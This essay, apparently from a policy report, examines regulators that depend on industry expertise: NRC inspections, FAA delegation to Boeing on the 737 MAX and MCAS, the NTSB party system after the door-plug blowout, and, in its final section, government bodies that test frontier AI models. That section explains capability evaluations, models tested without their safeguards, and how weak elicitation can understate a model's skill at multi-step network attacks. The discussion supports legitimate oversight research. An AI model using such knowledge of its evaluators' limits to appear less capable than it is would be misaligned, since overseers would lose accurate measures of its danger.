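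Davis-Besse is a particular reason to watch the inspections of corrective-action records, which are meant to show whether an operator recognises and fixes its own problems. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, the commissioners kept a regular team visit but cut it to once every three years and from four inspectors to two. At an average of 35 hours a year, the team will have little time to connect minor faults recorded in different parts of a plant.

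Outside checks on the NRC's own technical work are shrinking too. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, reviews the NRC's safety research every three years. A rule published in November 2026 would end those reviews and limit most of the panel's work to new or notable safety issues (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026)). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

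The NRC has also begun to let companies reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. Repeating a sound fuel test would waste money, and the agency promises that its staff will still review each application independently (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). But the Department of Energy inherited the job of promoting reactors, which Congress took from the safety regulator in 1974. When senators asked how the agency would judge whether the departments' data were valid, NRC chairman Ho Nieh did not answer directly.

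So far there is little evidence that the NRC can no longer do its job. Most of the officials and outsiders GAO interviewed were not worried about its ability to ensure safety or finish reviews on time. The agency approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. That shows it can work quickly with fewer people, but outsiders can't tell from the speed of an approval whether the reviewers missed something. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked the NRC which reviews and inspections it had postponed or narrowed to free staff for rewriting its rules.

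The NRC could do more to compete for experts. A 2024 law allowed it to hire people directly, offer more flexible pay and award bonuses. By July 2026 it had given $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 employees but had not used the direct-hiring or pay powers, according to GAO. Officials first wanted to finish a planning tool for working out which skills the agency would need most. They had delayed it several times and expected to complete it by the end of 2026.

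## The Boeing 737 MAX: safety approval handed back to the manufacturer

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks reactor operators with its own inspectors and computer models. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also employs engineers and inspectors, but it delegates much of the detailed work of approving an aircraft to the manufacturer's own staff. Most aviation authorities do something similar.

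The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of delegated safety approval going wrong. One of these aircraft crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor set off a flight-control function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Few people at the FAA had understood what this function could do.

### How delegation works

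A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner has to show that the design meets hundreds of FAA rules. It writes certification plans that explain how it will show this, for example by flight test or calculation. Somebody then has to accept the plans, examine the results and make a *finding of compliance*, a formal decision that the design meets a rule. The FAA can have its own engineers make the finding or delegate it.

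The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at a company as its representatives. Under the newer system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), it authorises a unit inside the company instead. Boeing has had such a unit since 2009. The unit's engineers work for Boeing but sign findings on behalf of the FAA.

Delegation gives the FAA access to people with the "technical intimacy" that Downer thought its own staff lacked. But the agency still has to decide which findings to keep for itself and check that the unit is doing its job, and both tasks require people who understand the aircraft.

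The FAA office that supervised Boeing's unit had 45 people, while the unit had about 1,500, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). That report came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team that the FAA set up after the crashes, with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, some of them apparently new to the work. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft families. If each engineer had spent half of an 1,800-hour working year on supervision, each member of Boeing's unit would have received about 14 hours of it a year. The same engineers also had to examine the findings that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing.

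On the MAX, the FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, and handed over more as the project went on. The review team did not think this was common practice. The delegation meant Boeing's employees were approving test methods as well as results.

### What MCAS was for, and how it changed

The 737 dates from 1967, and the MAX is its fourth generation. Because Boeing was changing an approved design, it had to show compliance only for the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected.

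The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. One such condition is the wind-up turn, in which a test pilot flies fast and steadily tightens a turn. FAA rules require that the pilot has to pull harder on the control column as the turn tightens, and the MAX was at risk of failing this requirement.

Boeing used software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to fix the problem. A sensor on the fuselage measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When this angle grew too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose dropped and the pilot had to pull harder on the control column. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, or balance it so that they don't have to keep pressing on the controls.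 Using it to change how the column felt was new, and the rules did not cover it.

In early 2016, after flight tests showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Moving the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS movement from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The original version also activated only when sensors measured a high g-force, as in a tight turn. Boeing removed that condition because a slow stall does not produce such a force.

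This left MCAS dependent on the angle-of-attack reading. The MAX has a sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes. A single false reading could therefore set it off.

Boeing counted on the pilots to deal with that, assuming they would recognise the problem in one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move it 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which a pilot could easily correct. Left alone, though, the low-speed version would run for about nine seconds and move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees. It could also start again after the pilot had corrected it. Boeing reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would rebalance the aircraft each time.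 On the Indonesian flight, operated by Lion Air, MCAS activated more than 20 times while other alarms were going off.

The reliability calculation was also generous. Boeing classed a false activation as "hazardous" in parts of the aircraft's range of speeds and manoeuvres, and a hazardous failure must not happen more than about once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing multiplied the chance of the system failing by the chance of the aircraft being in one of those parts at the time. It put the second chance at 1 in 1,000, although both aircraft that crashed got into trouble soon after an ordinary takeoff. A system that failed once in 10,000 flight hours would therefore pass, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run, and using it this way was not standard in the industry.

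### What reached the FAA

Boeing's safety assessment and its analysis of combined failures covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements, when the system worked only at high speed. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017 with Revision E. The review team found no documented safety analysis of any revision after C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment.

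Boeing's analysis of combined failures already included a case in which one angle-of-attack sensor failed and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had rated this case catastrophic, the highest severity, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS and missed what a single false reading could now do. It kept the analysis for internal use, although the European regulator had recommended including it in the certification material.

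The FAA received some of the safety documents, but only when it was about to authorise official flight tests, too late to influence the design. They contained summaries without the detailed assumptions. Many were updates of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. Neither the certification plans nor the preliminary safety assessment mentioned that MCAS had been extended to low speed. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own engineers, but later delegated them to Boeing's unit.

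The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in a June 2020 timeline that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the low-speed change. Key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots would need said they did not.

Boeing was keen for pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. A draft of the pilots' operating manual described MCAS, but Boeing removed the description in early 2016, at about the time it extended the function to low speed. There was no formal process for getting specialists in safety, operations and human factors to agree to the change. As a result, neither the FAA board that assessed training nor the pilots fully knew about MCAS.

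At least some of this was deception. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a $2.5 billion settlement with federal prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud the following year.

### Two panels on delegation

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that, with adequate involvement and oversight by the FAA, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". On the MAX, however, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The review team thought a staff shortage might have contributed. It also found that some FAA engineers had limited experience and knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft.

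It reported signs of "undue pressure" on the Boeing engineers who made findings for the FAA, which relied on them to report problems. The agency's own interviews had already found this pressure and led to corrective action. An engineer with a question about a finding had to try to settle it inside Boeing's unit before going to the FAA's experts. Engineers could contact the experts directly with technical questions about an agreed method, but then had to submit a summary of the conversation.

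A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary was more favourable to delegation in its January 2020 report. It defended delegation as a way to use expertise that the government could not realistically match, and warned that radical changes could make flying less safe. The difference in staffing supports its point about expertise. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on a travel blog that favours delegation, puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400 and the number of Boeing engineers at 40,000 or more.

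The special committee could also point out that US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years, as the chair of the international review acknowledged. That record is hard to reconcile with the idea that delegation is reckless, though better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed to it. It is also weaker evidence about aircraft like the MAX, where software connects systems that engineers could once assess separately.

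The two panels disagreed mainly about how well the FAA had supervised Boeing. Neither proposed that the agency hire enough engineers to do all the work itself.

### Skill, information or scattered knowledge

The FAA failed to question the design largely because it lacked information. The review team believed that FAA engineers who knew the details of MCAS would probably have asked for a formal paper on the new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface on the tail that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. If so, the FAA had people who could have recognised the danger. However, the team knew where to look because two aircraft had crashed, while the FAA's engineers would have seen MCAS as one change among many.

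Some of the information was missing because the FAA had too few people to get it or had delegated the documents that contained it. The agency also had too little expertise in human factors, the study of how people use machines and make mistakes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found very few specialists in this field in the FAA's certification service. The assumption that pilots would react in three seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, and versions of it went back to the 1960s. The review team could find no research behind it. Test pilots know which failure is coming, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight, and NASA researchers had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even to events they expected.

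Boeing overlooked this too. It did not single out MCAS for human-factors review, so nobody designed a test of how a crew would cope with it. Its engineers regarded MCAS as familiar because a version was already flying on a military tanker, although the tanker's version, unlike the MAX's, compared readings from two sensors. Each Boeing team assessed the safety of the system it had designed, and the reviewers could not identify an independent group that combined the results. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, even the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

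This weakens the usual case for delegation. Boeing's unit could offer the FAA separate experts on the sensor, the software and the cockpit. But the danger came from how all three together affected a startled crew, and it is not clear that anyone at Boeing understood that combined effect. An FAA engineer in closer contact with Boeing would still have had to work it out.

The second crash is harder to blame on missing information, because the FAA knew soon after the Lion Air accident what MCAS could do. In a December 2018 risk assessment, it estimated that the worldwide fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, relying on a 7 November order that told crews to respond by using two switches to cut electric power to the stabiliser. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had suggested the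 same step on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, and that crew landed safely.

Once the power is off, pilots have to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser, which gets harder as the aircraft flies faster and further out of balance. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power and then could not turn the wheel. The FAA had relied on the same assumption about pilots that had proved wrong in the original design.

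The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames "regulatory capture", and one exchange partly supports this. FAA staff rightly asked whether the many small differences between the MAX and the previous 737 might add up to a need for more pilot training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for counting them together and that the guidance didn't require it, and the FAA accepted this in January 2016. Industry lobbying also helped produce a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more, but Congress passed it in October 2018, after the MAX had entered service. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, the evidence for capture is stronger here than in the Gulf of Mexico. But capture cannot explain why engineers who had never heard of the low-speed change failed to object to it.

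### The 2020 law, and what an expert panel found

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened it. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any later changes to them, including systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual engineers in a manufacturer's delegated unit. It must also review the safety assessment of a new and critical feature before delegating findings about it, and expand its human factors staff. Managers who interfere with the unit's engineers can face penalties.

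The law also required an outside panel to examine manufacturers with delegated authority, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and finished its work in February 2024. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, found that Boeing had reorganised the unit so that managers had fewer chances to punish its members, but managers could still do so through decisions about pay and temporary layoffs. Some engineers officially had new supervisors but still reported to their old ones. Boeing could not give the panel any measures of whether its reforms were working.

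The panel was also worried about the loss of expertise at both Boeing and the FAA. Experienced members of Boeing's unit had retired or left during the pandemic, and those who remained had less time to train newcomers. FAA staff described a similar loss in the office that supervised the unit. Boeing's human-factors group had set the standard for the industry when the company designed the 757 and 767, but reorganisations and staff cuts had since weakened it. Delegation depends on the manufacturer having the experts the overseer lacks, but Boeing was having to rebuild its expertise in human factors.

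FAA staff had meanwhile come to rely on Boeing's unit for information outside its delegated work. The panel heard that staff sometimes asked the unit's members about suppliers and quality control. This looks like data dependence, since the agency was asking Boeing employees about matters it could have inspected itself.

Interviewees also described cases in which Boeing and FAA managers agreed to overrule both the FAA's oversight team and the Boeing engineers acting for the agency, without consulting them. The panel relied on interviews for this and did not report how often it happened. Managers also decided against specialists' views at Davis-Besse, and better training for the specialists would not have helped in either case.

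### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug (a cover for an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair nearby rivets, and the aircraft left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

The design played no part in this accident, so the relevant approval was the aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which confirms that an individual finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019, and its own inspectors had signed every one since, including this aircraft's. When they signed it, cabin panels already covered the door plug, so an inspector had little chance of noticing the missing bolts.

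The FAA responded by putting more inspectors in Boeing's factories. Its administrator, Michael Whitaker, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had relied too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspection. The FAA also limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. Fortune (2025) reports that it sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. A single MAX sells for many times that, so the production limit gave Boeing a much stronger reason to improve. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

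### What Boeing has regained

In August 2023, before the door-plug accident, FAA officials tried to give Boeing back the right to issue airworthiness certificates. View from the Wing reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the officials had used no objective criteria. For the 787, whose certificates the FAA had taken over in 2022 because of production defects, they had relied on just three inspections.

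The next attempt was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the agency had seen "comparable production quality findings" whichever side issued the certificates, so it let Boeing issue all of them for both models from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

Eight months of alternating weeks gives each side about 17 weeks, a much better basis for comparison than three inspections. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and may have been more careful than they will be in a few years. The comparison also can't reveal defects that both sides tend to miss, such as a missing bolt behind a cabin wall. The FAA could learn more by opening up some of the aircraft that Boeing has passed.

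The FAA says the change frees inspectors to look for problems earlier in production. This makes sense after the door-plug accident, because an inspector who sees a repair before workers cover it can check much more than one who signs off at the end of production. The benefit depends on the FAA using the time that way. The agency has promised to continue its inspections and audits and to keep inspectors at Boeing's factories.

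Boeing has not regained the same freedom over new designs. On 3 August 2026 the FAA approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, after almost a decade of review. The agency says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on the MAX-7's flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts (FAA (2026)). These are the areas where it had missed the danger of MCAS. Boeing also had to change the flight-control software and the alerting system, and redesign the engine's anti-ice system, which could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure.

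Boeing's delegated unit still makes findings on the FAA's behalf. In May 2025, the agency renewed the unit's authorisation for three years.

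## US air accident investigation: borrowing the manufacturer's engineers

After the door plug blew out, a second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, or the Board), needed Boeing's engineers. The Board investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't write safety rules, ground aircraft or fine a manufacturer. The FAA lets a manufacturer's employees make official findings on its behalf, whereas the Board lets them help gather evidence but not decide what it means.

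Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 and attached it to the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Investigators who faulted the FAA for approving a bad design were therefore criticising another part of their own department. In 1974 Congress removed the NTSB from the department, reasoning that investigators had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency, according to the NTSB's *1999 Annual Report* (2000).

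The Board has always been small. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, it has about 400 employees to cover roughly 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus another 500 accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. In 1999 its aviation office had 130 people, according to Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999), or one for every 15 cases. Most of those cases involved small private planes. But explaining an airliner crash can depend on understanding how a single hydraulic valve behaves, and the people who know that valve best usually work for the company that made it.

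### How the party system works

The NTSB deals with this by making such companies *parties* to the investigation, under the terms of its *Certification of Party Representative* and the attached guidance. The investigator-in-charge, an NTSB employee, picks organisations whose staff or products were involved in the accident and that can send people with useful technical knowledge. After an airliner crash, these are typically the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. The FAA is a party by law, but no other organisation has a right to join.

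The Board bars lawyers, insurers and anyone representing people with claims from taking part in the investigation, so victims' families are excluded. Company executives generally can't take part unless the investigation needs their expertise. Each company employee who joins signs a statement agreeing not to withhold relevant information and certifying that they are not there to prepare for litigation.

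The investigator-in-charge then divides the work among groups for areas such as the engines, the structure or the flight recorders. A Board investigator chairs each group, and the parties' engineers help to examine wreckage and collect records. The engineers must take their findings to the chairman first, and need permission to share them with colleagues outside the investigation. But the Board wants companies to get the facts they need to fix a dangerous part quickly.

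Before leaving the site, every member signs the group's field notes, and anyone who disagrees with a passage adds a written objection. The chairman turns the notes into a factual report. The parties can comment on its accuracy but can't block it, and the Board puts it in a public file called the docket.

The Board's staff analyse the facts without the parties. Parties may submit their own proposed findings but must send copies to the other parties. The president nominates the five Board members and the Senate confirms them. The members debate the staff's draft report at a public meeting and vote on the probable cause. Parties cannot speak to them during the meeting. A party that breaks the rules can lose its place in the investigation.

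The Board therefore relies on the manufacturer's engineers to help establish the facts but tries not to rely on their judgment. Facts and judgment are harder to separate in practice than on paper, because gathering facts means deciding which valve to take apart, how hot to make it in a test, and which factory records to request. The Board has the legal authority to decide how to run tests and who runs them, but a group chairman who doesn't know the part well may take the manufacturer's advice on what to test.

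### Whether rival companies keep each other honest

Supporters of the system argue that the parties' conflicts of interest cancel out. An airline facing lawsuits over a pilot's mistake has good reason to point out a faulty part, and the manufacturer has good reason to point out the mistake. Norman Mineta, a former chair of the House aviation subcommittee, told Salon that he could not recall a party ever withholding information.

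The crash of American Airlines flight 587 in New York in November 2001, which killed 265 people, set two parties, Airbus and American, against each other. The co-pilot had moved the rudder back and forth after the aircraft hit another plane's wake, and the tail fin broke off. The Board could give more weight to the rudder controls Airbus had designed or to the training American had given the pilot. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* reports former chairman Ellen Engleman Conners's claim that both companies put intense pressure on Board members. She said the lobbying had caused delay but not changed the outcome.

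The Board's members changed the order of causes that their staff had proposed, giving more prominence to the rudder design and less to American's training, and two members dissented. The Congressional Research Service offers the innocent explanation that the new order matched the Board's latest recommendations. But both companies lobbied at the stage from which the rules are meant to exclude them, even though each had a rival on the other side.

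Having parties with opposed interests helps less when they all benefit from waiting. After a United Airlines 737 crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people, investigators narrowed the cause to the wind or the rudder. Salon reports that Boeing and United then found rudder problems on another 737 during routine maintenance, but did not tell the Board until they had run tests. Neither Boeing, which made 737s, nor United, which flew them, stood to gain from a false alarm about the rudder. This resembles the game that Coglianese and colleagues describe, in which two firms with the same interests both keep quiet.

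Boeing eventually found through its own testing that the rudder system could jam, and reported this to the Board. The redesign cost well over $100 million. Jim Hall, the Board's chairman, cited Boeing's disclosure as proof that the party system worked, and it is good evidence that a manufacturer's engineers will sometimes report expensive faults. But by the time Boeing reported the fault, another 737 had crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people.

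Rivals also can't expose a fact they don't know. When TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people, investigators wanted to know whether air-conditioning equipment near the centre fuel tank had helped turn the fuel into flammable vapour. Boeing told the Board that it had no studies on the question, but it did have one. Getting the study released took three years, the involvement of a Senate subcommittee chairman and federal auditors, and a freedom-of-information request. Boeing blamed a misunderstanding between its commercial and military divisions.

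Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for some of the TWA families, wanted the Board to admit experts hired by victims' families. He said that in other cases such experts had found evidence the parties had missed. Cynthia Lebow, who was leading a study of the Board for RAND, a non-profit research institute, objected that families lack technical expertise and that lawyers would rush to sign them up as clients. Her first objection does not answer O'Reilly, since he was asking the Board to admit engineers. The second is more serious, because companies are candid with the Board partly because it keeps its work separate from the lawsuits.

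### RAND's study and what the Board adopted

Hall had asked for Lebow's study, RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000), as criticism of the party system grew. The study used quantitative and qualitative methods to examine the Board's staffing, training, procedures and dealings with companies.

Lebow gave Congress early figures in May 1999, as Salon reported. The Board's staff worked an average of 52 hours a week, against 42 in industry. Forty percent of its most experienced employees said they were getting no training, and RAND judged the pay "not competitive". These shortages weaken the separation of facts from judgment, because an investigator who has no time to learn a new flight-control system is more likely to accept the manufacturer's account of it.

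Lebow and colleagues concluded that the party system usually works well, but that its conflicts of interest are inherent and could damage an investigation's integrity or reputation. RAND thought the concern had grown because companies now had more to lose. Experts quoted by Salon thought the EgyptAir crash of October 1999 could cost the companies involved up to $600 million. Congress has barred courts from using the Board's statement of probable cause, but lawyers can use the facts in its reports.

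RAND wanted private consultants and academics to become full members of investigations, but it didn't recommend abolishing the party system. It suggested that the Board begin by surveying government laboratories, universities and independent companies for people it could call on. An aerodynamics professor would not know a particular Boeing valve as well as its designer, but could often tell whether the designer's explanation made sense.

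The Board adopted only part of this. By 2007 it had a formal agreement with NASA, worked closely with several military laboratories, and regularly consulted academics. According to the Congressional Research Service, these outsiders still mostly played a supporting role, while the manufacturers and airlines sat in the working groups. Under the Board's guidance, parties can almost never send outside consultants to these groups.

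The Board tried to improve training by moving its academy for investigators into a new building in Virginia in 2003. But the academy's income covered only about 8% of its costs, and federal auditors suggested that giving up the building might be the cheapest option. The Board also sought to expand to 475 staff from 2008, but in March 2025 it still had about 400.

### Boeing and the missing records

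The door-plug investigation shows how the system works when the main party holds much of the evidence. Investigators soon obtained the plug, which had landed in a garden in Portland. There was no damage where the bolts should have been, which indicated that they were missing before the plug came off. Boeing also supplied a photograph that its employees had sent one another in September 2023. It showed the closed plug with no bolts in the three visible positions.

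To find out why, the Board needed to know who had opened the plug and what they had been told to do. Boeing's procedures required a record of the work, but investigators could not find one. On 6 March 2024, two months after the accident, the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to senators that Boeing had provided neither the record nor the names of the 25 people on the factory's door team. Boeing said there would be no record to share if nobody had documented the work. It said it had already given investigators some of the names, and it sent the full list after the hearing.

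A week later Homendy wrote to the senators that the Board still did not know who had done the work. Security footage from the factory might have helped, but Boeing kept it for only 30 days, and the repair had taken place more than three months before the accident.

The Board had legal powers it could use when Boeing was slow to provide the names. But it could not force the company to produce a record that nobody had made, and having more engineers of its own would not have helped. Investigators had to reconstruct the work from interviews, messages and other factory documents.

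On 25 June 2024 a Boeing executive gave journalists unpublished information from the investigation and commented on possible causes. Two days later the NTSB sanctioned the company for this, as it announced in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to the information that investigators were gathering. The NTSB also said it would subpoena Boeing to attend a hearing in August, where the company would not be allowed to question other participants, and would send details of the disclosures to the Justice Department. Boeing admitted that some of its comments had "overstepped" and apologised, according to Flying's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Sharing Door Plug Blow Out Investigative Details*.

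The Board could have expelled Boeing from the investigation, but ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* suggests it may have wanted to keep the expertise of Boeing's employees. If so, expulsion is a weak threat against the company that built the aircraft. The Board chose a cleverer sanction, because Boeing still had to supply information but no longer received any in return.

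The ban on public comment helps the Board control how an accident is explained. The Board thought Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the individual responsible for the door-plug work. In its June 2025 finding of probable cause, the Board instead blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also found that weak FAA oversight had contributed. The Board blamed Boeing even though the company had taken part in the fact-finding, and its independence from the transportation department made it easier to criticise the FAA.

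### Why so few investigators can manage

An accident investigator has an easier starting point than a regulator reviewing a new system such as MCAS, because the investigator knows that something has failed and can work backwards from it.

The Board's investigators also have evidence that the operator doesn't control, because the Board can take charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders before anyone at the company has interpreted them. But evidence can be lost before the Board secures it. The cockpit voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines aircraft kept only the latest two hours of sound, and it recorded over the sound of the blowout before anyone secured it.

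The Board can go to court to enforce a subpoena for company records. In 1999 it rarely used this power, and O'Reilly thought it was being far too trusting. Cooperation can help investigators, because an engineer working beside them may mention a test they would not have known to ask for. But the TWA study shows the risk of relying on cooperation alone.

The public docket adds another check, because rival companies, independent engineers and the families' experts can read the factual reports and look for mistakes. A manufacturer would also find it awkward to dispute a measurement that its own engineer signed at the site.

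The Board still has to persuade others to act on its conclusions. By its own count, regulators and industry had adopted more than 82% of its recommendations by 1999, but some took many years to be adopted. After the TWA explosion, it urged the FAA to reduce flammable vapour in fuel tanks. The FAA did not propose a rule requiring equipment to do this until November 2005, more than nine years after the crash.

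## Government bodies that test frontier AI models

The NTSB cannot order anyone to act on its findings, but it can subpoena a manufacturer's records and take charge of the wreckage. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, which test frontier AI models for their governments, have no such powers and get access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has been able to use legal powers against developers since August 2026.

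All three bodies are young. Britain founded its institute in November 2023, and it now belongs to the science ministry. The United States founded its institute the same year within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since changed its name again, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

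### How a test works

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The UK institute focuses on whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, break into computer networks or manipulate people. Its testers measure the model's abilities and check its *safeguards*, the training and filters meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. Testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses, so they prefer to measure ability on a version without safeguards. Only the developer can supply that version of most frontier models, because they run only on the developer's computers.

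Even without safeguards, a model may do badly because the testers have set it up badly. Improving its instructions or tools, or training it further, can raise its score. Researchers call this *elicitation*. According to the think tank IFP, which has estimated what the US centre would need to do its job, evaluators try many set-ups, then read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was flawed.

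Good elicitation matters most on long tasks. One of the UK institute's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each step right 95% of the time and that a single mistake ends the attempt. It will finish 0.95³², or about 19%, of its attempts. If better tools raise its success on each step to 98%, it will finish 52%. Engineers who have worked with the model for months may know how to gain those three points, but an outside tester with a few weeks may not, and would then report that the model is much less dangerous than it is.

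### Staff, pay and computing power

The UK's AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article. The institute itself claims more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Its staff came from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, who once ran OpenAI's governance team, was its chief technology officer and became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

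Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, perhaps worth ten or more times their government pay. Some described the job as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his shares in Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and as of May 2026 investors might soon value it at $900 billion.

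The US centre has perhaps 30 staff, based on the statement in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that the UK institute has more than three times as many. Transformer adds that people in the field widely regard the US centre's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work at OpenAI on alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend. The centre has a similar pay problem. IFP's estimate assumes an average technical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. The centre would need special hiring powers to offer senior researchers more.

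The UK institute has almost six times the funding of the US centre according to Transformer, and about eight times according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV. Both estimates roughly fit the two budgets. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the UK institute's at £66 million a year, or about $88 million. The US centre received $10 million from Congress for 2026, or about $15 million counting its share of a two-year federal loan. In October, the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

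IFP calculates that the US centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million. IFP sets computing power at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or nearly $6 million of the $84 million. That would pay for a lot of testing, but it is far less than the centre would need to train a frontier model from scratch and see how its behaviour develops.

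The European Commission reported that the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that figure included lawyers, economists and administrators. Many of them work on parts of the AI Act unrelated to testing models, so the total is a poor measure of how well the office could challenge a developer's evaluation.

People with the right skills do join governments for less money, but not in large numbers. Whether they stay depends partly on politics. In April 2026 the White House removed the US centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Hiring from developers gives a government body people who know how frontier models work, but it can also draw the body into disputes involving their former employers.

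### Access by agreement

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it publicly, fearing it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks worldwide. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published results six days after the announcement. The institute could do this because Anthropic agreed. It has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models.

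Britain still relied on persuasion at the end of the year. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

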